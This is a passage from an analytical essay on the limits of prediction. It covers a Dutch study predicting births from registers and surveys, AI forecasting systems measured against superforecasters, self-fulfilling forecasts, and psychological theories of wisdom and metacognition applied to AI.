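Precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, here 96 out of 175, or 55 per cent. Recall is the share of actual parents whom the model identified, here 96 out of 150, or 64 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

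F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) = 0.59.

A perfect model would score 1. A model scores well only if precision and recall are both high, so one that always predicts "no" gets nothing. These are the main results:

| Data | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Basic demographic facts | 0.19 |
| Registers | Language model | 0.57 |
| Registers | Transformer trained on life histories | 0.57 |
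| Registers | Decision trees (best) | 0.59 |
| Survey | Basic demographic facts | 0.25 |
| Survey | Stated intentions only | 0.64 |
| Survey | Decision trees (best) | 0.76 |

The best models scored about three times as high as those that used only basic facts such as age, education and number of children, but this exaggerates the improvement. The basic model scored 0.19 on the register data because it predicted a child only when the estimated probability was above a half, which was rare. Predicting a child for everyone would have scored 0.26. A fairer measure is how often a model gives a higher probability to a person who had a child than to one who did not. On the register data, the basic model did this for 79 per cent of such pairs and the best model for 89 per cent.

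Both winning models combined many small decision trees, an established method. The transformer, trained on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events, did no better. The language model received each person's history as about three pages of text. Its score is weak evidence of what language models can do, because the text included a prediction from a decision-tree model, and the team attributes most of the performance to that prediction. It was also a small model from 2024, and the team had limited time on the secure computer. A current model might predict more accurately from the same registers.

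Some signs suggest that a superintelligence would not find much more. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child, and combining models did not help. Data on more people would probably not help much either. The best register model improved little after its first 100,000 training examples, although it had about four million, and the best survey model improved little after about 1,000. These results describe particular models, and a method that used richer data might benefit from more examples.

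### Comparing the survey with the registers

The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because 22 per cent of the people in the survey data had a child, compared with 15 per cent in the registers. The survey's share was higher because many people left early. Those who had already reported a birth in 2021 counted as having had a child, while the rest had no known outcome, so the data contained too few people without a new child. A higher share of births makes a high F1 score easier to get, because there are more parents to find and fewer other people to mistake for them.

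Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for the survey's training data, which reduced the best survey model's score to 0.68. They then removed some of the parents from the test data so that 15 per cent had a child there too, and the score fell to 0.63. This is still above 0.59, but with so few people in the test, the difference could be due to chance.

A better comparison applied both models to the same survey members. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The survey model had the advantage of learning from other members of the same panel, but it learned from fewer than 2,000 people, while the register model learned from millions. Each source also contained information the other lacked. When Sivak and colleagues also gave a version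 of the survey model the register model's predictions, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68.

### Simulating conception

No model could be expected to score 1, because having a child depends partly on luck. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance mattered. They took the first three from real women in the survey. Every simulated woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive throughout that time. Whether she conceived in a given month was random, with a probability that depended on her age and a randomly assigned level of fertility. Whether the pregnancy led to a birth was also random. Other women had a child only if their contraception failed.

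A couple who started trying in January 2021 had about 27 months to conceive for a child to be born by the end of 2023. Most couples who try for that long succeed. A couple with a 20 per cent chance of conceiving each month would almost certainly do so in that time, while a couple with a 5 per cent monthly chance would have a 25 per cent chance of failing (0.95²⁷).

Sivak and colleagues then trained a simple model on the simulated people's ages, partnerships and intentions. Its score is an estimate of the predictive ceiling, because only chance could cause its remaining errors. The ceiling depends heavily on how many births follow contraceptive failure. If 1 per cent do, the ceiling for the survey is about 0.94. About 17 per cent of Dutch births are unplanned, and if all of those followed contraceptive failure, the ceiling would be about 0.86. No model could then identify the parents of those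 children in advance, so recall could not exceed about 83 per cent. For the registers, the two ceilings are 0.96 and 0.88.

The best survey model's 0.76 is well below these ceilings, but better data and methods might not close the gap. The simulation leaves out separations, new partners and changes of mind, which in real life sometimes result from a chance meeting or a lost job. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to foresee such events to reach the ceilings, so the true limit is probably lower.

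In another respect, the ceiling may be too low, because the simulation treats all differences in fertility between women of the same age as chance, and medical tests could reveal some of them. Sivak and colleagues accept this, but add that much of the remaining variation depends on events in cells that nobody is likely to measure. A superintelligence might measure more of these events than people can, but it would have to do so for each couple, every month.

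This kind of chance matters much less when predicting totals. If each of a million people independently had a 15 per cent chance of having a child, the number of parents would usually be within about 700 of 150,000. But a forecast could still be badly wrong if something like a recession changed everyone's chances at once.

### What the registers left out

People's stated plans about having children were the most useful variable in the survey. Only 38 per cent of the survey models beat a model that used only these plans. When Sivak and colleagues removed the plans from the best model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, about the same as the score for plans alone. Dozens of other facts about a person, taken together, were therefore about as informative as their stated plans. The plans were useful partly because respondents could answer that they or their partner were already expecting a child.

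People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within a year or two. A model that learned this from the data did slightly better than one that assumed everyone's stated plans would come true. People know things about their lives that no register contains, but a model may estimate more accurately than they can how often such plans work out.

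In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning. Experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, he thought, but a planner would also need "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is about to leave half empty, and another that a machine is standing idle. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarises Hayek as arguing that such knowledge often changes too quickly for anyone to centralise it and use it well.

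Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the people who have the knowledge and let prices coordinate them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. A society can therefore use knowledge that no single mind has. This doesn't help predict births, because nobody can learn from prices that a particular couple decided last week to try for a child.

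Hayek also claimed that this sort of knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". The Dutch survey suggests this is too strong, since two questions were enough to turn people's plans into a useful variable. But the answers reduced each person's plans to one of nine categories and could be out of date within weeks.

### Asking more questions with AI

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and can process far more information than a human planner. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out from its sales data. In their model of a firm, local managers should control their shops as long as only they have local knowledge. Once headquarters can have it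 too, central control becomes more attractive, especially if the shops' decisions affect one another.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that headquarters also have unwritten knowledge, and that AI could pass it on to small independent businesses. He also doubts that the model supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek. But his reply is about who will make decisions, and he too assumes that AI can turn unwritten knowledge into something other people can use.

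*Hivemind* (2026) proposes that AI assistants record people's reasoning as they solve problems at work. If one employee has trouble with a login system, her assistant can then retrieve what a colleague worked out three months earlier. According to the paper, these records would capture only traces of what people know, and would miss physical skills and knowledge that an organisation holds collectively. A system might learn some of those physical skills by watching people work or by practising with a robot body.

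AI can also interview people. Good interviews get more detailed answers than surveys, but they cost too much to run on a large scale. Researchers have therefore begun to compare AI interviewers with human ones, as in *Can AI interview?* (2026), an experiment with 41 participants.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested whether such interviews improve predictions. They asked American homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer that could ask follow-up questions spoke to 139 people, 154 answered a fixed list of questions, and professional interviewers spoke to 24. The AI covered more themes than the professionals and found more customer needs for the same money.

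The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each person in the first two groups, a language model that uses the person's answers to predict how they will respond to something new. These twins predicted reactions to real advertisements better than models given only people's demographic details. But twins based on the AI's longer and richer interviews did no better than twins based on the fixed questions. Some errors arose because the twins reasoned carefully where people had reacted on instinct. Others arose because the advertisements involved matters that the interview had not covered. Adding a person's response to one similar task improved predictions of their ratings, because it provided relevant information that a longer interview did not necessarily include.

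Better interviews could probably improve predictions of births too, for example by asking couples whether they agree with each other or what they are waiting for. But an interviewer cannot learn a decision that a couple have not made yet, so the system would have to predict it.

### Unpredictable from which data?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling life outcomes "unpredictable" without saying which information the predictions used. They write the true outcome as the current prediction plus everything that separates the two. Let x and y be the predictors and outcomes that researchers have recorded, and x* and y* the ones they would have with perfect choice and measurement. Let f(x; y) be the prediction that a model trained on the outcomes y makes from x, and f* the true relationship. Then

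y* = f(x; y) + [f(x*; y) − f(x; y)] + [f(x*; y*) − f(x*; y)] + [f*(x*) − f(x*; y*)] + ε.

After the current prediction, the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Source of error | Example for births |
|---|---|---|
| f(x*; y) − f(x; y) | Missing or badly measured predictors | The registers do not show who is pregnant |
| f(x*; y*) − f(x*; y) | Missing or wrong outcomes in the training data | People without a new child are under-represented in the survey |
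| f*(x*) − f(x*; y*) | An imperfect model | The model misjudges how age and partnership combine |
| ε | Chance | A couple happen not to conceive |

The first three errors are epistemic and the last is aleatoric. The equation is true by definition, because the terms before ε cancel to leave f*(x*). It doesn't show how large each part is, and nobody can calculate the parts separately without knowing x* and f*. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers cannot know how close they are to the limit, and should say only how predictable an outcome is with current data and technology.

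Yan and Rahal criticise Lundberg and colleagues for leaving out this qualification when they ask why some life outcomes are difficult to predict. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "irreducible". Lundberg and colleagues call an error irreducible if no model could remove it using the same variables, so the effect of Lola's grandparents counts as irreducible. Yan and Rahal consider it reducible because somebody could have asked about her grandparents.

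Yan and Rahal are right that a low score doesn't prove that an outcome depends on chance. But they go too far when they write that predictability "can only be asserted when all epistemic errors are eliminated". An accurate prediction shows that an outcome is at least that predictable, whatever errors remain. Showing that it cannot be more predictable is harder, but knowing how the outcome comes about can help, as it does with a record of coin flips. The Dutch simulation uses knowledge of human reproduction in the same way, though with much less certainty. Yan and Rahal co-wrote that study, and they acknowledge in it that some of what they count as chance may be ignorance.

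Predictability also depends on when the prediction is made. Roughly a quarter of the births in the Dutch competition came from pregnancies that had begun by the end of 2020. Pregnancy tests that December would have revealed most of them. Even without such tests, the best register model was better at identifying people who had a child early in 2021 than those who had one later. A couple who first met in 2022 had no pregnancy to detect in 2020 and no shared plan to ask about. A system that kept collecting data could eventually predict their child's birth, but probably not three years ahead.

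## Forecasting elections, conflicts and markets

Elections, conflicts and markets are hard to forecast partly because voters, governments and traders read forecasts about themselves and may act differently as a result. Experts also have a poor record of predicting political and economic events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions and found them barely more accurate than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. Researchers now measure AI systems against them.

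### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the FiftyPlusOne model gave the Democrats a 79 per cent chance of winning the Senate, while *The Economist* gave them an even chance. These figures come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), in which Morris grades his own team's model. The Democrats won, so the first forecast has a squared error of (0.79 − 1)², or 0.04, and the second has 0.25, where lower is better. If they had lost, the errors would have been 0.62 and 0.25. One election is therefore weak evidence of which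 forecaster is better.

Suppose that q is the event's true probability, given everything the forecaster could have known. The expected score is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second part is the same for everyone, so if q is 0.7, nobody can expect a score below 0.21.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that those they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that an analysis of about a million questions found crowds on four forecasting platforms generally calibrated but consistently biased in some of the most consequential areas. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast very useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone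 who forecasts a 20 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

### From a news search to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that gathers evidence for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a leading one from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and keeps the relevant, recent results. Several models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

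Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has published the instructions it gives its own bots. Each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Most forecasters also begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If a country's government has fallen in 6 of the last 60 quarters, a forecaster might start at 10 per cent for the next quarter and go higher if a coalition partner has just threatened to leave.

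AI systems can do far more of this research than people can. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He used to think AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now suspects that people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for the analysis.

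The same model can give different answers to the same question, so many forecasting systems run it several times and combine the results. If five attempts give 20, 25, 30, 35 and 80 per cent, the median is 30, and the 80 has little effect. Combining answers reduces errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that all the attempts share.

A chatbot's forecast also depends heavily on what its search finds. Before the midterms, Wheeler (2026) informally tested ten chatbots in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*. When they consulted polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both houses of Congress. Without those sources, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. A superintelligence would also need polls, or some other way to find out what voters were thinking.

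### The standings in late 2026

Testing a system on past events can reveal the answers to it, as the corrected hospital figures showed with flu forecasts. The answers may be in the model's training data or in an article that its search should not have returned. *AI Forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that narrowly beat superforecasters on old questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111, although leaks affected 1.65 per cent of its search results. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, avoids this problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, as Epoch AI explains. Metaculus does the same in its tournaments, and hides the human experts' forecasts so that bots can't copy them.

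ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from forecasting sites and are more often about one-off events. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on market questions, and that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. By Harford's October column, the best AI scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

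On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 50. Harford explains that a forecaster who gave a 68.9 per cent chance to each of several events that all happened would score 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are now answering different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rightly objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

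On the market questions, forecasters see the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A tie between AI and superforecasters on these questions may therefore show only that both stayed close to the market price.

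The Metaculus tournaments are a fairer test, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
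| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means the teams were equally good. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the professionals did. The gap had almost closed by the summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters to a good team made it worse.

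In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the others, though Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type to be sure. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots were more accurate, it was often by a larger margin.

AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at these questions about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. Even a correct answer might not be useful to a voter, since crashes might be more common after Democratic wins only because a weak economy helps the opposition get elected. To measure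 whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that chance gives these forecasts a high irreducible error and that human forecasters are already close to it. In terms of the expected Brier score, they think q(1 − q) is large and (p − q)² is already small for human forecasters.

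So far the prediction has held, since AI systems have caught up with the best human teams but have not clearly passed them. This is weak support, because a system that was about to overtake people would also match them first. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to show whether they were still gaining. If the limit is where Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, the scores should stay near zero for years while the underlying models keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it isn't clear how much to allow for people's minor faults, such as poor calibration, so a small AI lead might not count against their prediction.

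The scores can't show how close people are to the limit. Someone who knew every true probability would get the same score as the superforecasters, 0.097, if each event had a true probability of 11 or 89 per cent. If most of the events were in fact nearly certain, forecasters with that score could still improve a great deal.

Some of the error in election forecasts does not seem to be due to chance. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races, taken the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the betting market Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. By that day, many people had voted and most of the others had made up their minds. An honest answer from every voter would have removed nearly all the uncertainty, so most of the remaining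 error was probably epistemic.

A superintelligence that could interview millions of voters might therefore easily beat today's forecasters on the eve of an election. Its advantage would come from better data, and human forecasters with the same interviews might do almost as well. Different methods tend to reach similar results from the same public polls. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis that found markets no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the midterm race. The markets did better only near the end, when the polls were out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger two years before an election, when the candidates may not be known and a recession could still occur.

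### What forecasters got wrong about AI

People have been noticeably worse at forecasting AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that forecasters would have done fairly well if they had taken what the leaders expected within six months and predicted it would take six to 18. His own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 also underestimated progress, although many readers had accused him of believing the leaders' hype.

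Both human and AI superforecasters made this mistake. Alexander's example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

The habit of favouring the status quo may be partly to blame. It works for most political questions but fails when something is speeding up. Company leaders may also have known about results that were not yet public. The misses are not fully independent, because faster progress than expected makes dozens of forecasts wrong together. Some other forecasts overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

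### Forecasts that change what they predict

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* concludes that political forecasts will always be less accurate than weather forecasts, because governments and businesses respond to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain. But the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes come true even when people react to it, if the forecaster allows for their reaction.

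Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when she seems likely to win, so that her share of the vote is

s = 0.6 − 0.2f,

where f is the share that a trusted forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 0.6, she gets 0.48. If the forecaster publishes 0.48 instead, she gets 0.504. The forecast comes true only when s = f, so f = 0.6 − 0.2f, which gives f = 0.5.

A published forecast of a candidate's vote share can be exactly right whenever voters' reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so at least one forecast from 0 to 1 must be exactly right. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react. A forecaster who thought the reaction was half as strong as it is would publish about 0.545, and the candidate would get 0.491.

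If voters' response to a published forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there can be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the candidate gets 55 per cent if the published figure is below 50 per cent, because her supporters rush to help, and 45 per cent otherwise. Any published forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and any other is too high. More intelligence would not help, just as it did not help Laplace's demon with the electrician's lamp.

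Large electorates probably rarely behave like this, because different people react at different points. If the result instead fell steadily from 55 to 45 per cent as the forecast rose from 45 to 55 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent would come true. A jump is more likely when one person decides, such as a general who will call off an attack if newspapers predict it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If a trusted system announces that a bank will survive, customers leave their money there and it survives, but if the system announces that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Since both forecasts would be accurate, the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone, yet its choice decides what happens to the bank.

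In financial markets, a good forecast can remove the change it predicts. If everyone learned that a £100 share would be worth £120 next week, buyers would push the price close to £120 today, and next week's rise would disappear. A superintelligence could profit by keeping its forecast secret, but its own purchases would raise the price and gradually reveal the forecast. Harford reports that AI systems have so far forecast interest-rate decisions about as well as markets do.

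### Opponents who choose at random

An opponent can also make herself hard to predict on purpose. Suppose an army can attack a city worth 3 points or a town worth 1, and the defender can guard only one of them. Attacking a guarded place gains nothing. If the attacking general always chose the city, the defender would guard it. Her best plan is to choose at random, attacking the city with probability ¼ and the town with probability ¾. The defender's average loss is then the same either way:

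- guarding the city: ¾ × 1 = 0.75
- guarding the town: ¼ × 3 = 0.75.

A superintelligent defender who knew this plan, and everything else about the general, could not reduce its losses. It could always predict an attack on the town and be right 75 per cent of the time, but each attack it missed would do three times as much damage.

The plan works only if the choice is really random and stays secret. People who try to act randomly without help tend to fall into patterns, such as switching too often, which a superintelligence could probably exploit. If the general throws dice instead, the defender would have to see the dice or notice the preparations. Thousands of soldiers cannot move without leaving traces, so a plan that was impossible to predict might be obvious from satellite pictures a few days later.

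A general who chooses her plan of attack at random is still predictable in some respects. She has no reason to include a plan that is bad whatever the defender does, so a superintelligence could confidently predict that she will not march her army over a glacier in January. Governments also have a reason to limit randomness in their decisions, because their allies need to know what they will do.

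## Whether a machine that knows a great deal is wise

A government with a perfect forecast of a war would still have to decide whether to fight it. The American management theorist Russell Ackoff thought computers could never make such decisions wisely. He explained why in a 1988 address, published in 1989, that also popularised the pyramid of data, information, knowledge and wisdom.

### Ackoff's pyramid

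Ackoff put data at the bottom of his hierarchy, as symbols that record what people or instruments observe. Processing turns data into information, which answers questions such as "when?" or "how many?" For example, a weather station's daily temperatures are data, and the average for July is information. Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions. Ackoff placed understanding above knowledge, and wisdom above that, though later versions usually omit understanding. Frické (2019), in *The Knowledge Pyramid*, quotes Ackoff's estimate that the average human mind is 40 per cent data, 30 per cent information, 20 per cent knowledge and 10 per cent understanding, with "virtually no wisdom". Frické notes that these numbers seem to have no basis.

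Ackoff thought the levels below wisdom make people more efficient, while wisdom makes them effective by leading them to do the right thing. A factory that finds a cheaper way to make landmines has become more efficient, but someone still has to ask whether it should make them. According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (2023), Ackoff expected machines to take over efficiency because people can program its logic. But he thought that ethics depends on how people reach a decision, not on whether they follow rules, and that values belong to the person who acts. He concluded that systems that generate wisdom are "ones that man will never be able to assign to automata".

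Part of this argument is out of date. Language models learn mostly from examples, so a skill no longer has to be reducible to rules before a machine can acquire it. But this doesn't answer Ackoff's point about whose values the machine would act on.

### Questions come before data

*The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) compares how popular textbooks describe the pyramid. The textbooks typically define each level in terms of the one below, but they agree less about what turns one level into the next and say little about wisdom. Frické mentions another survey, in which 45 researchers produced 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge. Such disagreement doesn't make the concepts useless, since biologists also disagree about what a species is.

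Frické's own objection is more serious. He argues that people don't reach knowledge by filtering data. When a voltmeter's needle points to 2, recording "the voltage is 2 volts" requires a theory of electricity and of how the meter works, so some knowledge has to come before the data. He also points out that no number of records about individual rattlesnakes can logically imply that all rattlesnakes are dangerous.

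The pyramid also encourages people to collect data in the hope that it will be useful. Frické quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's story of a man who wrote down everything he observed all his life and left the notes to the Royal Society, where they were useless. A good question shows what to collect, as it did in the simulated room with the colour-changing balls, where more red-blue collisions would not have helped.

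The rattlesnake argument proves less than the voltmeter one. Data can't prove a general law, but they can make it more probable. But a Bayesian reasoner needs hypotheses to start from, which in Solomonoff induction are programs, so Frické is right that data alone are not enough.

The four words still name different things, but this criticism refutes the idea that each is a refined form of the one before. A hospital can have a patient's readings without a diagnosis, or a diagnosis without a decision about treatment. But a doctor's knowledge of pneumonia determines which tests to order, and the patient's wishes may determine whether to order any. So judgement about what matters is needed at the start as well as at the end. Frické likewise concludes that wisdom uses data, information and know-how but is not distilled from them.

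### When more data bring more ignorance

Sardar, in *The smog of ignorance* (2020), argues that collecting more data can increase ignorance. He describes three kinds of ignorance. Plain ignorance includes lies and prejudices, which get into large datasets along with the facts. Vincible ignorance includes things we know we don't know and could find out with time and effort. Invincible ignorance concerns questions that never occur to us because of what we take for granted.

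Sardar's article is an accidental example of how errors persist. To show the power of big data, he quotes a 2013 book's claim that Google can track flu "just about as well as official data", although Google had stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

Extra data can mislead people, but it should not harm an ideal reasoner. In Shannon's terms, two sets of data together always carry at least as much information about a question as either one alone. A reasoner who could judge how reliable each source was would lose nothing by reading many lies, and might learn something about the people who told them. Plain ignorance is therefore mainly a problem for readers with limited time or poor judgement of sources. Invincible ignorance is harder to escape. It resembles the problem Fauriat describes, that no system can certify from the inside that it has considered the right possibilities.

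### Theories of wisdom

Psychologists now study wisdom as a way of handling difficult problems, rather than as a large store of knowledge. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Daphne, a leading heart specialist, consults a much more junior colleague because he knows a patient's history better. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what could have caused it. Most people would call both actions wise, but wouldn't describe solving a hard integral that way.

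Johnson and colleagues compare several theories, including these five:

| Theory | What wisdom involves |
|---|---|
| Berlin Wisdom Model | Expertise in important and difficult matters of life, including how values vary and how to manage uncertainty |
| Balance Theory | Using knowledge for the common good by balancing different people's interests, and the short and long term |
| MORE Life Experience Model | Reflecting on experience to gain the resources to cope with life's challenges |
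| Three-Dimensional Model | Curiosity about life, compassion, and willingness to question one's own beliefs |
| Wise Reasoning Model | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking and combining other viewpoints, and allowing for change |

Researchers usually measure wisdom by presenting a dilemma and scoring the person's reasoning. In one of the Berlin group's problems, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the test-taker has to say what she should consider and do. Someone who says only that 15 is too young gets a low score. Someone with a better answer might first ask whether she is seriously ill or lives somewhere with different customs, and then say what would usually be best.

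The theories overlap considerably. In the published version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues identify a common core of recognising the limits of one's knowledge, adapting to context, balancing interests and combining perspectives, which they call perspectival metacognition. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) They add that most people show some wisdom and some folly.

### The case for metacognition

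According to Johnson and colleagues, people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list, for example, or the situation may be unlike anything seen before. The system may be chaotic, like the weather, or may keep changing, like the link between web searches and flu cases. The best answer may take too long to compute. Two values may conflict and share no common scale, or the decision may change what the person wants, as having a child often does. A superintelligence could make some of these problems easier with better data or more computing power, but neither would create a common scale for conflicting values.

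Johnson and colleagues think people manage such problems at two levels. At the lower level, people use strategies for deciding what to do, such as rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and formal calculations. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". At the higher level, people use metacognition to seek missing information, choose between the strategies and check that the result makes sense. Daphne does this when she notices that she doesn't understand the symptoms, asks her colleague, considers whether his experience applies to this patient, and accepts his view.

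Johnson and colleagues argue that AI is especially weak at metacognition. Models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They say that improving AI's metacognition would make it more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. They are wary of training AI to follow a fixed set of values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They would rather train it to reason wisely, and let people and machines keep revising their values.

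This account of wisdom also fits a skilled fraudster, who knows what he doesn't know, sees things from his victim's point of view and adapts to each situation. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Imagining and building wise machines* writes that wisdom in this sense helps an agent fulfil its values but doesn't define them. The published paper acknowledges that metacognition is only part of wisdom, and that most theories also include concern for others.

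Johnson and colleagues suggest that concern for others may be the best policy even for a selfish person, who has to deal with the same people again and protect a reputation. This reason would be much weaker for a superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The researchers also point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. But nearly everyone in such studies already cares about others to some extent, so the finding is weak evidence about machines that might not.

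### Saying "I don't know"

Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is the easiest part of wisdom to test. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p)c

by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If wrong answers cost three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If they cost nothing, as in many ordinary tests, it should always guess.

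The forecasting results are encouraging here, because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence. AI systems could hardly have matched superforecasters in 2026 if they had been badly overconfident. But those systems have to give a probability every time, so the scores don't measure whether a model would express doubt unprompted. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), which tests AI agents that face conflicting knowledge, treats accuracy and humility as separate qualities. It cites AbstentionBench, which found that models trained to reason at length fail on questions that have no answer.

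Asking models how humble they are is much less informative. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) had language models and human experts assess people with these disorders and fill in a humility questionnaire. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, and the models' scores varied much less (a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 8.1). But in both groups, the decisions of those with higher scores agreed no better with their own ratings of how well a person was functioning. The questionnaire measured how the models describe themselves, and their training text includes a great deal about how a humble person should answer.

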